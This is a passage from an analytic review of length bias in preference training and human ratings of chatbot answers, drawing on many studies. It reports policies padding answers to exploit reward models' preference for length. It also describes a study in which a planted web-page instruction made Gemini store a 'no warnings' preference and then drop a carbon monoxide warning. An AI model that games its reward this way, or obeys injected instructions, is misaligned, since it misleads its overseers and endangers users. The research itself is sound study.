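Preference pairs often favor longer answers only slightly. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogues from Anthropic and on summaries of Reddit posts. In the dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as the preferred or rejected answers. Lowering β made them longer still, as the formula for mean length predicts.

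Park and colleagues trace the growth in length to answers outside the training data. When they rated answers with the trained models' implicit scores, length had little or no relation to the score for answers in the dataset, but it explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in scores for the policy's own, much longer answers. DPO trains only on the fixed pairs, so no rater marks down an answer that has become too long.

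However, part of this second correlation follows from the arithmetic. When the policy picks the tokens, the average of log(π / π_ref) at each step is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The scores of the policy's own answers therefore tend to rise with length, whatever the policy has learned. The 30% to 46% figure shows how the implicit score behaves on such text, but it is weaker evidence that a mistaken preference for length caused the growth.

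Park and colleagues also tracked a DPO run on the dialogues over two passes through the data. Within the first tenth of the first pass, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked. Further training lengthened the answers without raising the win rate. Other developers also noticed that DPO stops improving early. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learns to write at length, which raises the win rate, and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

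### Three changes to DPO

Length-regularized DPO, which Park and colleagues propose, subtracts α points per token from the reward in the objective. In the example at the start of this section, this would replace the bonus a with a − α, and α = 0.002 would keep the mean length at 200 tokens. Working backwards from the new optimum to the preference pairs gives the score difference for the Bradley-Terry formula:

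β log(π / π_ref) for the chosen answer − β log(π / π_ref) for the rejected answer + α × (chosen length − rejected length)

The new term makes the policy learn less from a pair when the longer answer won, though its plus sign may seem to reward length. The term accounts for part of the reason that answer won, which leaves less for the policy to learn. When the shorter answer won, the term is negative, and the policy learns more. Style control similarly accounts for length in chatbot rankings.

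Length regularization brought answer lengths close to those of the starting model. Compared with standard DPO at the same β, the win rate was slightly higher for dialogues and slightly lower for summaries, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. Standard DPO with a high β also keeps answers short, but it limits every other change to the model too. Length-regularized models with a lower β wrote answers of about the same length and won more often, by close to 20% for dialogues and 15% for summaries. In the two-pass run, the regularized model kept improving throughout and ended with a higher win rate than standard DPO and answers almost half as long.

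Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the starting model from the formula and use the average log probability per token:

score = (β / length) × log π(answer)

Meng and colleagues also require the chosen answer to win by a set margin. Dividing an answer's log probability by its length is essential here, because every token has a probability below one and so adds a negative number to the total. If the average is −1 per token, a 300-token answer totals −300 and a 100-token answer −100. Without the division, training would have to make long text far more probable for the longer answer to win. When Meng and colleagues left it out, their models wrote long, repetitive text, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another.

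Standard DPO avoids the worst of this problem because it compares each answer's probability with its probability under the starting model, so every score is zero at the start of training. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability. It was 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. But they note that DPO's answers were not longer than SimPO's, so this correlation doesn't reliably predict how much a model will write.

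Lu and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback with all of these methods. The win rates are length-controlled figures from AlpacaEval.

| Method | Tülu 2 13B: tokens | Win rate | Llama 3 8B Instruct: tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 262 | 10.0% | 421 | 22.9% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 | 23.2% |
| Length-regularized DPO | 250 | 13.4% | 377 | 27.4% |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8% | 375 | 31.3% |
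| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 375 | 32.0% |

DPO lengthened Tülu's answers by 42% but left Llama's unchanged, although both models were trained on the same preference pairs, so the pairs alone don't determine how much answers grow. Lu and colleagues think Llama was more stable because Meta had already put it through RLHF and DPO. SamPO had the highest win rate with both models, but it still lengthened Tülu's answers by 29%. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another change to DPO's formula, which cut answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

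Removing the bias towards length can also make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia on the Anthropic dialogues, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. Where the dataset's preferred answer was "I'll give you the links", the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still chose SimPO's answers over the starting model's 79% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO's. Combining DPO with ordinary training on the chosen answers gave the best result, 86%, with answers of 41 tokens. On the Reddit summaries, SimPO also wrote the shortest text and won only 33% of comparisons.

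### GRPO's division by length

Standard GRPO can also lengthen answers when the reward does not favour long ones. It divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer. A bad answer of 100 tokens is therefore penalised four times as heavily per token as an equally bad one of 400 tokens, so the policy can reduce the penalty per token by making bad answers longer. For good answers, the division favours short ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, using mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Under standard GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. When they removed the division by length and a second division by the spread of scores, growth slowed and wrong answers became much shorter. They also found the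 division by length in all five open-source versions of PPO they checked, although it is not in PPO's published formula. The size of the effect is disputed. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes much of it to training on incorrect answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers it minor in GRPO, because good and bad answers roughly balance, but more serious in a related algorithm called GSPO. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO wrote longer answers when it was wrong, as the explanation predicts, but hard problems could also cause both the errors and the length. In preference training, the division acts alongside anything the reward model has learned about length, so it may have contributed to the doubling of Qwen3-8B's answers.

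## Whether ratings keep rising with length

In the formula for mean length, every extra token adds the same bonus, so a weaker KL penalty always means longer answers. With the earlier bonus of 0.002 points per token, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average answer from 328 tokens to 1,480. If ratings instead peak at some length and the reward model learns this, answers stop getting longer near that length. The outcome therefore depends on how ratings change with length, which most analyses of length assume rather than measure.

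### What would count as a peak

Arena's style control gives length a single coefficient, so the model treats extra length as either always helping or always hurting, even if voters' preference reversed at some length. The length-controlled win rate uses a tanh instead of a straight line, which levels off but never turns down. A positive coefficient could therefore appear whether ratings rose without limit, levelled off, or peaked at a length that few answers in the data exceed.

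A quadratic curve fitted to ratings can peak even when the ratings never stop rising with length. For example, if ratings follow the logarithm of length and are measured at ten lengths from 100 to 1,000 tokens, the best-fitting quadratic peaks at about 970 tokens. A sounder test for a peak is whether ratings rise with length among the short answers and fall among the long ones, in both cases by more than chance would explain. The French votes from Compar:IA meet only the first condition, because extra length still helped a little among the longer answers.

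Another weakness of vote charts is that they can hide a peak in ratings, because they usually plot the win rate against the difference in length between two answers. For example, ratings might peak at 50 tokens for a question about boiling an egg and at 3,000 tokens for a story. If two models write 50 and 150 tokens about the egg, and 1,000 and 3,000 tokens of story, the shorter egg answer and the longer story win. On the chart, the longer answer loses at a gap of 100 tokens and wins at a gap of 2,000, as if people's preference for longer answers grew with the gap.

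Pooling different questions can hide peaks even when the chart shows absolute length. Suppose people rate an answer 4 out of 5 at its ideal length and 3 at half or double that length, and the ideal is 50 words for some questions, 100 for others, 200 for others, and so on. If 100-word answers come in equal numbers from questions for which that length is too long, just right and too short, their average rating is 3.3. Answers of 200 words have the same mix and also average 3.3, so the pooled curve is flat although every question has a peak. Pooling can also create a peak that no question has. If the longest answers in a dataset come from a weak model that repeats itself, ratings drop at the longest lengths because of the model.

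An experimenter could avoid both problems by having people rate answers of every length to the same prompts. Hu and colleagues came closest to this by using reference answers in five length bands. The win rate fell in the longest band, but the judge was an AI. The large collections of human votes and ratings from Scale AI and NVIDIA don't have this design.

### Two thousand tokens more or less

The strongest sign that ratings keep rising with length comes from Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Users of Scale's chat application choose a model to talk to, and the application occasionally asks them to compare an answer from that model with one from a rival. They can decline before seeing either answer. If they accept, they pick the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad".

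The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Scale counts ties separately, so two evenly matched answers would each win less than half the time. That is why 20% is further from 50% than 67% is, and the difference doesn't show that being too short hurts more than being long helps. If an answer's side makes no difference, the longer answer won 67% of comparisons with a 2,000-token gap, the shorter won 20%, and 13% were ties. Excluding ties, the longer answer won 77%.

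Two thousand tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, and Scale found that the win rate kept increasing as the difference in length grew. The voters asked the questions themselves, and about 60% of them took part in three comparisons or fewer, so they were not professional raters who had learned a house style. This result is evidence against the view that people soon tire of long answers.

Still, the chart shows differences in length, so it has the same weakness as the egg and story examples. An answer that is 2,000 tokens longer than another must have at least 2,000 tokens itself, and people rarely get such an answer to a simple question. Most Showdown prompts were conversational, and coding made up 12.4%. The largest gaps probably came from a minority of prompts that called for long documents or programs, where the shorter answer may have been incomplete.

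Large gaps in length also come from particular models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash often wrote long answers. When Scale controlled for length alone, Pro fell from first place to fourth and Flash from fifth to tenth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. If the Gemini models wrote the longer answer in many of the most unequal pairs, some of the 67% may reflect a preference for Gemini. Scale's regression separates length from model strength, but it uses a single coefficient for the difference in tokens, so it cannot detect a peak.

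Formatting and loading time also influence ratings, and their effects are harder to remove. Longer answers tend to contain more Markdown, and users favoured richer formatting. They also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought. Long answers normally take longer to finish, so a chart of win rate against length includes some of this effect. The chart also doesn't account for one answer always coming from a model the user was already talking to. Scale adjusts its rankings for all of these but warns that unmeasured differences may remain.

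The Showdown votes are good evidence that, across everything people ask, a much longer answer usually beats a much shorter one, but they don't show whether a 3,000-token answer would beat a 1,000-token answer on a question that needed only 1,000.

### Helpfulness and verbosity in the HelpSteer ratings

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets address this question more directly because people scored each answer instead of only choosing between two. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 annotators scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, judging each answer on its own. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used stronger models, about 1,000 annotators and at least three ratings per answer. Its annotators each rated two answers to the same prompt, one after the other.

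| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |
| Average verbosity score | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| Correlation between helpfulness and verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Correlation between helpfulness and length | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Helpfulness gained per 1,000 extra characters | 0.45 points | 0.10 points |

The last row gives the slope of the best-fit line for predicting helpfulness from length. It is calculated from the other rows by multiplying the correlation by the standard deviation of helpfulness and dividing by the standard deviation of length. In HelpSteer2, the slope was less than a quarter of its earlier value.

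Wang and colleagues interpret the lower correlations as a sign that the new annotators were less influenced by verbosity. But the same annotators could have produced both results if ratings rise steeply with length around 500 characters and slowly around 1,500. The prompts also differed. HelpSteer's averaged 2,492 characters, because many included a text to summarise or search, while HelpSteer2's were mostly conversational and averaged 713. We can't tell how much of the drop in correlation came from longer answers and how much from the prompts, the models or the more careful rating.

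Comparing answers side by side may add to the preference for longer ones, because a fuller answer exposes the gaps in a shorter one, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. HelpSteer's annotators saw no second answer, yet they still tended to rate verbose answers as more helpful. The association was weaker in HelpSteer2, where annotators did see a second answer.

Neither correlation can show whether ratings peak at some length. If answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words receive ratings of 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1, the correlation between length and rating is zero. The 0.06 in HelpSteer2 is consistent with ratings that stay flat, rise slightly, or rise and then fall as answers get longer. A regression in the first paper predicted helpfulness from the other four scores and accounted for 73% of the variation, but it fitted a single slope for verbosity, so it couldn't detect a peak either.

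A much better test would be easy to run, because verbosity has only five levels and the ratings are public. Someone could compare answers to the same prompt and calculate how rated helpfulness changes from each level of verbosity to the next. If helpfulness peaks at a middle level, the changes should be positive below that level and negative above it.

A verbosity score could suit this purpose better than a word count because it puts questions with different ideal lengths on a common scale. Under the guidelines in Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators score verbosity relative to what the prompt called for. The answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while one that says yes, restates the question and gives reasons is verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore receive different scores.

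However, the guidelines might also create a peak in ratings. They reserve the top helpfulness mark for answers that are to the point and contain nothing unnecessary, so annotators who follow them have to mark padding down. Under the same guidelines, verbosity should usually have no direct effect on which answer annotators prefer, and they should slightly favour the shorter of two answers that seem tied. A decline in ratings from these annotators would be weaker evidence about ordinary users than a decline in votes cast without such rules.

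Even under these rules, the preferred answers in the 40,476 comparisons were longer than the others, by 3.6% for prompts in languages other than English, 8.7% for general prompts, 10.6% for science and mathematics, and 19.4% for code. Under the guidelines for code, annotators were to consider whether a program had enough comments, which may explain part of the largest gap.

In the last step of preparing NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, Wang and colleagues discarded about a tenth of the samples because annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Some of these annotators may have disagreed because one wanted detail and another wanted a short reply. The remaining ratings are more consistent, but they may understate how much the length at which ratings peak varies between people.

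Chen and colleagues estimated that people in PRISM who asked for shorter answers more often in other conversations still rewarded length strongly, though less than average. The average length weight was 5.56 points, and it was 0.78 points lower for someone one standard deviation above average in such requests. Requests in the same conversation had no detectable association with its ratings. The answers in PRISM were short, though, so even someone who dislikes long-windedness may seldom have seen an answer longer than the length they would rate highest.

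There is therefore little direct evidence that human ratings eventually fall as answers get longer. There is better evidence that they level off, including the French votes. The smaller slope in HelpSteer2 is also consistent with leveling off, though differences between prompts could partly explain both results.

### A bend at 100 tokens

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured how reward models' scores change with answer length. They trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 pairs of Anthropic's dialogues, then trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from the answer's length alone. This network could learn almost any curve, including one that rises and then falls.

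After 200 training steps, the score rose nearly linearly with length below 100 tokens. Above that, the curve was much flatter and in some cases fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues use the curve to correct the reward model.

The curve shows the scores of reward models, which at best approximate raters' judgments, and these models were trained on one older set of short exchanges. HelpSteer lists the average response in Anthropic's dialogues at 311 characters, or about 70 tokens. The bend is therefore not far above the average length, and the flat part is based on the less common long answers. With few long answers to learn from, a reward model might give them similar scores even if raters had clear preferences among them.

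The curve also pools answers to different prompts. To make its predictions correlate with the scores as strongly as possible, the second network has to learn the average score at each length. But Wang and colleagues point out in HelpSteer2 that a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. If the prompts with long answers received lower scores overall, the average would fall at long lengths even if no rater had preferred a shorter answer. Subtracting each prompt's average score before fitting the curve would remove this problem.

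The reward models still favoured longer answers despite the flattening. The Qwen model agreed with the human choice in 80.7% of test pairs when people had chosen the longer answer, but in only 56.9% when they had chosen the shorter one. For Gemma, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%. A reward model whose curve levels off can still favour the longer answer in most of the pairs it judges, if those pairs lie on the steep part of the curve.

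Zhao and colleagues leave open whether human preferences are independent of length. They expect that people often want more detail, particularly in summaries and answers to open-ended questions, so a reward model whose scores are unrelated to length might also be wrong.

### What a peaked reward would do

To see how much a peak would matter, replace the linear bonus aL with a quadratic:

length part of the score = −(c/2) · (L − m)²

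Here m is the length with the highest score and c sets how sharply the score falls on either side. The slope at any length is c(m − L). If the slope at 200 tokens is 0.002, as in the linear example, and the peak is at 350 tokens, then c = 0.002 / 150, or about 0.0000133.

The preference for the longer answer in this example is slight. On length alone, a 350-token answer scores 0.15 points more than a 200-token answer and would win 54% of comparisons.

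As before, the starting model's lengths follow a bell curve with mean μ = 200 and standard deviation σ = 80. Multiplying that curve by exp(score / β) gives another bell curve, with

mean length at the optimum = (μ/σ² + m · c/β) / (1/σ² + c/β)

This is a weighted average of the starting length and the peak. As β shrinks, the peak gets more of the weight, but the average cannot go past the peak.

| β | Linear reward | Reward with a peak at 350 tokens |
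|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 328 | 269 |
| 0.01 | 1,480 | 334 |
| 0.001 | 13,000 | 348 |

Both rewards have the same starting slope, so raters who compared only answers of around 200 tokens could hardly tell them apart. The peaked reward also makes answer lengths more uniform. At β = 0.01, it reduces their standard deviation from 80 tokens to 26, while the linear reward leaves it at 80.

Growth in length can stop even if ratings never fall. Suppose the score follows the same curve up to 350 tokens and then stays level. With a very small β, the policy produces almost no answers below 350 tokens, but an answer of 1,000 tokens scores no higher than one of 400. Among answers of at least 350 tokens, the policy keeps the starting model's proportions, and their mean length is 381 tokens. Runaway growth therefore depends less on whether human ratings eventually decline than on whether the reward model has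 learned where they stop rising.

### Padding in spite of a peak

If ratings peak at a certain length and training reflects that peak accurately, answers would not grow far beyond it. So if ratings do peak and trained models still pad their answers, either training does not reflect the peak accurately or raters prefer longer answers than readers do.

The reward model may be wrong about lengths missing from its training data. In the quadratic example, suppose no training answer exceeds 250 tokens. At that length the score is still rising by 0.00133 points per token. If the reward model's score keeps rising at that rate beyond 250 tokens, the mean length at β = 0.01 becomes 1,053 tokens, three times the length raters prefer most. Judging by length alone, those raters would choose a 200-token answer over a 1,053-token one 96% of the time.

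Something similar may have happened when Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer3-Preference data for reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using a method related to GRPO, a KL coefficient of 0.01, and three reward models. The first reward model was trained on the English data on general topics, science and code, the second was trained on the multilingual data, and the third was an earlier NVIDIA model. The table gives the results on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores answers to difficult prompts.

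| Model | Average characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 3,020 | 62.4 |
| English reward model | 10,203 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual reward model | 2,946 | 69.8 |
| Earlier NVIDIA reward model | 3,558 | 80.7 |

Preferred answers in the English data averaged between about 1,800 and 2,300 characters, depending on the subject, with standard deviations of 1,200 to 1,300. An answer of 10,203 characters is more than six standard deviations above any of these averages. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy wrote answers far longer than those in its training data because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The multilingual data had the smallest difference in length between preferred and other answers, and training with the reward model trained on that data hardly changed the length of the policy's answers.

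Another test supports this account. When both the right and the wrong answer were concise, the English reward model chose the right one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was verbose, this fell to 59.8%. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

Human raters might still have liked the long answers from this run. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music with letters, the policy trained with the English reward model added a guide to the notation, an explanation of its choices, a list of software and tips on composing. Wang and colleagues argue that a beginner might welcome these extras, and that skipping a section is easier than asking for a missing one. If they are right, ratings might level off at great length rather than fall. The score on Arena Hard also rose, although an AI judge may share the preference for length. But training with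 the earlier NVIDIA reward model produced about three-quarters of that gain with answers only 18% longer than the starting model's, so most of the improvement does not seem to require answers of 10,000 characters.

A reward model's scores can also peak at some length without keeping the trained policy near that length. Zhao and colleagues had their Qwen reward model relabel 8,000 pairs and trained a policy on them with DPO. The policy's answers to AlpacaEval's instructions averaged 254 tokens, compared with 148 when the same reward model chose the best of eight answers. DPO trains only on fixed pairs, so a flat or falling score at 250 tokens cannot stop the policy from writing answers that long. The comparison is only suggestive, because best-of-n selection is also limited to answers that the starting model already produces.

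The length that raters score highest may not be the length that helps a user most. If ratings peak at 350 tokens but a user gets the most from 150, then even perfect training on those ratings would make answers too long for that user. At β = 0.01, they would average 334 tokens, more than twice the most useful length. Wang and colleagues did not require subject expertise from the annotators of the general prompts, and suggest that these annotators may have favoured explanations suitable for beginners. An expert would probably want a shorter answer. Beginners may also benefit from length only up to a point. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that every 100 extra words in a tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. However, students who were already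 confused may have received longer replies, so length may not have caused the difference.

Finally, the reward model might learn one average peak and apply it to every prompt. Suppose a model writes an average of 50 tokens about boiling an egg, with a standard deviation of 20, and 700 tokens about a tax return, with a standard deviation of 160, and that readers need those lengths. Training with a single peak at 350 tokens and β = 0.01 would move the egg answer to 154 tokens, about three times as long as it should be, and cut the tax answer almost in half, to 360. The average of the two would fall from 375 tokens to 257, so a developer who tracked only average length would think the model had become more concise.

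## Whether longer answers serve the reader

Few experiments seem to test what people gain from longer answers rather than how they rate them, and the main one here is small.

### Catching the model's mistakes

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to check GPT-5's answers to 15 questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. A typical question is whether a short statement depends on a certain assumption. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, both written by GPT-5. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the analysis unchanged, so a careful reader could notice that the two didn't match.

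The answers were 42 to 150 words long. Friedman and colleagues divided them into thirds by length and estimated how often participants correctly judged the answers in each third (95% intervals in brackets).

| GPT-5's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 24.5% (12.7 to 42.2) | 54.2% (36.2 to 71.3) | 30.7% (16.9 to 49.1) |
| Correct | 71.5% (53.3 to 84.7) | 81.1% (72.2 to 87.6) | 79.5% (54.2 to 92.7) |

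Length made little difference when GPT-5 was right. When it was wrong, participants caught the error in about half of the medium answers but in less than a third of the short and long ones. Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium answers would do best, partly because of an earlier note-taking experiment in which people preferred more AI help but scored higher on a test after a moderate amount.

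The peak at medium length is uncertain because the intervals for wrong answers overlap. If the estimates are independent, medium answers lead short ones by about 2.3 standard errors and long ones by about 1.8, so only the lead over short answers passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The design is a bigger problem because each question appeared at only one length, and the seven wrong answers were split across three length bands, with only two or three in each. One or two easy questions in the middle band could have produced the whole peak. Friedman and colleagues suggest a follow-up that gives the same content in 50, 100 and 150 words.

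Even the long answers were short for a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether 700 words serve a reader worse than 300. It does give some reason to doubt that more explanation reliably helps people notice a mistake. Participants mostly went along with GPT-5's conclusions, though some wrote that the reasoning seemed sound and contradicted the conclusion.

### Clinicians' preferences and safety scores

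The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* chose between answers and also scored them from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score meant a clinically meaningful problem. These scores are still opinions, but they are closer to what matters for a patient than a vote for the better answer.

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, received a negative score in 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings. Llama 3.3 70B received one in only 6.8% but ranked second to last in preference. Across the 12 models in the paper's table, however, the correlation between preference and the rate of negative harmlessness scores is about −0.06, so preference barely predicts safety. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that the two are negatively associated. The models also answered different sets of cases, and some had to interpret images such as heart traces.

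The connection is closer in individual votes. In about 5,200 comparisons with complete scores, the clinician gave the chosen answer a higher harmlessness score 54% of the time, the same score 42% and a lower score 4%. For accuracy, the chosen answer scored higher 61% of the time and lower 2%. Clinicians therefore rarely chose an answer they considered less safe, although liking an answer may have made them score it more generously.

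To see what drove the votes, the researchers predicted them from different groups of features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help and 1 if they predict every vote perfectly. Accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588. All the features together gave 0.731, so the two groups overlap a great deal. The researchers call length, clarity and completeness surface features and conclude that they outweighed safety. But clarity and completeness are the clinicians' own ratings, and an answer may be more complete because it includes a necessary warning. The paper gives no separate figure for length.

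Longer answers failed on harmlessness more often, with clinicians giving negative scores to 49.7% of them and 22.6% of the shorter ones. Difficult cases may explain part of this, because failures also rose with the length of the case description. These rates are also hard to reconcile with the table of models, where no model has a harmlessness failure rate above 18%. The study is reasonable evidence that an answer can win a comparison and still be unsafe, but weak evidence that length itself makes answers less safe.

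### What a short answer leaves out

Someone with a petrol generator and an attached garage might ask where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer has to mention carbon monoxide, even if the person didn't ask about it. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday questions like this one. Each question had two or three critical items, which could change the decision or protect the user, and two or three optional items, which were useful but safe to drop.

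The models answered each question with and without a stored note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". Two AI judges checked the answers for the critical items, and an item counted as missing only if both found it absent. Depending on the model, 4% to 16% of answers missed at least one critical item without the note, compared with 12% to 64% with it. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

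A user who sees only an answer that leaves out a warning can't tell that the warning is missing and may be quite satisfied, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that an answer was long enough.

Most of the loss came with shorter answers. Cahyono pooled results from all five models and three kinds of notes about the user, including notes that described the user as anxious. The notes raised the share of answers missing a critical item by 14 percentage points overall, but by only 3 points among answers of the same length. Each cell below gives the result without these notes, then with them.

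| Model | Median words | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 279 → 146 | 98% → 94% | 58% → 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 162 → 108 | 97% → 94% | 47% → 40% |

Every model included fewer critical items when it wrote less, but length was a poor predictor of completeness across models. GPT-6 Luna kept 94% of the critical items in answers of about 108 words, while Gemini kept only 88% in answers more than four times as long. About a hundred words were usually enough to cover the critical items if the model could identify them. All five models also cut optional items more heavily than critical ones, so they could distinguish between the two to some extent.

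In one version of the generator question, Gemini's ordinary answer was 333 words long and included a warning against running the generator indoors or in the garage. With the stored preference, Gemini answered in 23 words but still told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, windows and doors. Cahyono also had the models summarise a web page containing a planted instruction for AI assistants to remember that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini saved this as the user's own preference. It then answered the generator question with only "Under an eave or awning."

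In a short answer, a model can also make a choice that belongs to the user. Twenty of the questions depended on personal priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With the preference for short answers, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of its answers, DeepSeek in 33%, and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. The models almost never did this when the preference was absent.

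Cahyono tried two remedies under stronger pressure to be brief, when the stored notes described an anxious user who liked short answers and the question asked for simplicity. One was an instruction never to leave out decisive information and to mention any omitted details. For Gemini, this cut silent omissions from 54% of answers to 5%, but 58% still lacked a critical item, down from 68%. The other remedy made the model list the points the user must know before it saw the user's preferences, then include them in a short answer. This restored more of the content, reducing the share of answers that lacked a critical item to 44% for Gemini, and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek.

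These results make a good case against brevity for its own sake, but they don't show that anyone would be harmed. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% of its plans were harmful or uninformed without the stored preference and 22% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A capable model can fill in a missing warning from its own knowledge, but a human reader may not be able to. AI models also wrote and checked the questions, and the only human reviewer, Cahyono, is not an expert in the subjects. Every question involved a hidden risk or a difficult trade-off, so a short answer could always omit something important, which isn't true of simple factual questions such as the capital of France.

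### Measuring padding

Questions with one short, settled answer are the easiest place to measure padding. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark called YapBench from 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. It includes 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code and 60 unclear messages, such as "help" or "42", where the model should just ask what the user wants or acknowledge the message. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that was still correct, clear and sufficient. They then calculated

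excess = max(0, characters in the model's answer − characters in the shortest sufficient reply)

A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three groups. These are some of the 76 models tested:

| Model | Overall | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
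| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 235 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest excess of all 76 models, although OpenAI had called an earlier model in the GPT-3.5 series excessively verbose. Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but the correlation between release date and excess was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could be due to chance. A single model's excess also varied between the groups. GPT-5's median excess was 9 characters for factual questions but 273 for unclear messages.

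The published table omits models released since December 2025. It also reports length but not correctness, because Borisov and colleagues expected almost any modern model to get these questions right. But extra text can introduce mistakes into a correct answer. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury, then added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though the figures it gave put Pluto's at about half of Mercury's.

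The shortest sufficient reply is also not always the most useful one. If "About ten minutes." were the reference answer for boiling an egg, the fuller answer with times for soft and hard yolks would be scored as 149 characters too long, even though all the extra text is useful. YapBench avoids this problem by leaving out questions where people disagree about what is sufficient. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about open-ended questions, where it is much harder to tell padding from help. YapBench also did not test whether readers minded the extra text or understood the shorter replies better.

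Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, looked at what the extra text contained. Two of the researchers marked passages in 500 answers to mostly factual questions, using six categories:

| Category | Approximate share of the text |
|---|---|
| Minimal answer, whether right or wrong | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | 21% |
| Irrelevant information | 18% |
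| Reasoning and explanations | 11.5% |
| Conversational additions, such as "I hope that helps!" | 5% |
| Redundant information, such as a closing summary | 2% (the remainder) |

The last figure is the remainder after subtracting the other five. Irrelevant, conversational and redundant text together made up about a quarter of the total, and most readers could do without it. Another third was additional information or explanation, which is padding only for some readers. The two researchers agreed reasonably well on the 50 answers they both marked, and their main disagreement was over what was redundant.

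A quarter is probably too high an estimate of padding in ordinary chatbots, because much of the irrelevant text came from a few models that failed to stop. Microsoft's Phi-3-small, for example, averaged 1,463 tokens on questions about stories, where the reference answers averaged 7. GPT, Gemma and Mistral models devoted most of their text to the minimal answer. Newer models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, tended to add more information and explanation than older ones.

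Poddar and colleagues found that asking for only the minimal answer shortened responses by up to 88% and improved their quality score. But the score measured how closely the wording matched a short reference answer, so extra words lowered it even when they were useful. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, while "Paris. It is a center of art and culture" scores 0.2. So the improvement doesn't show that the shorter answers served readers better.

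### Accuracy and the length of reasoning

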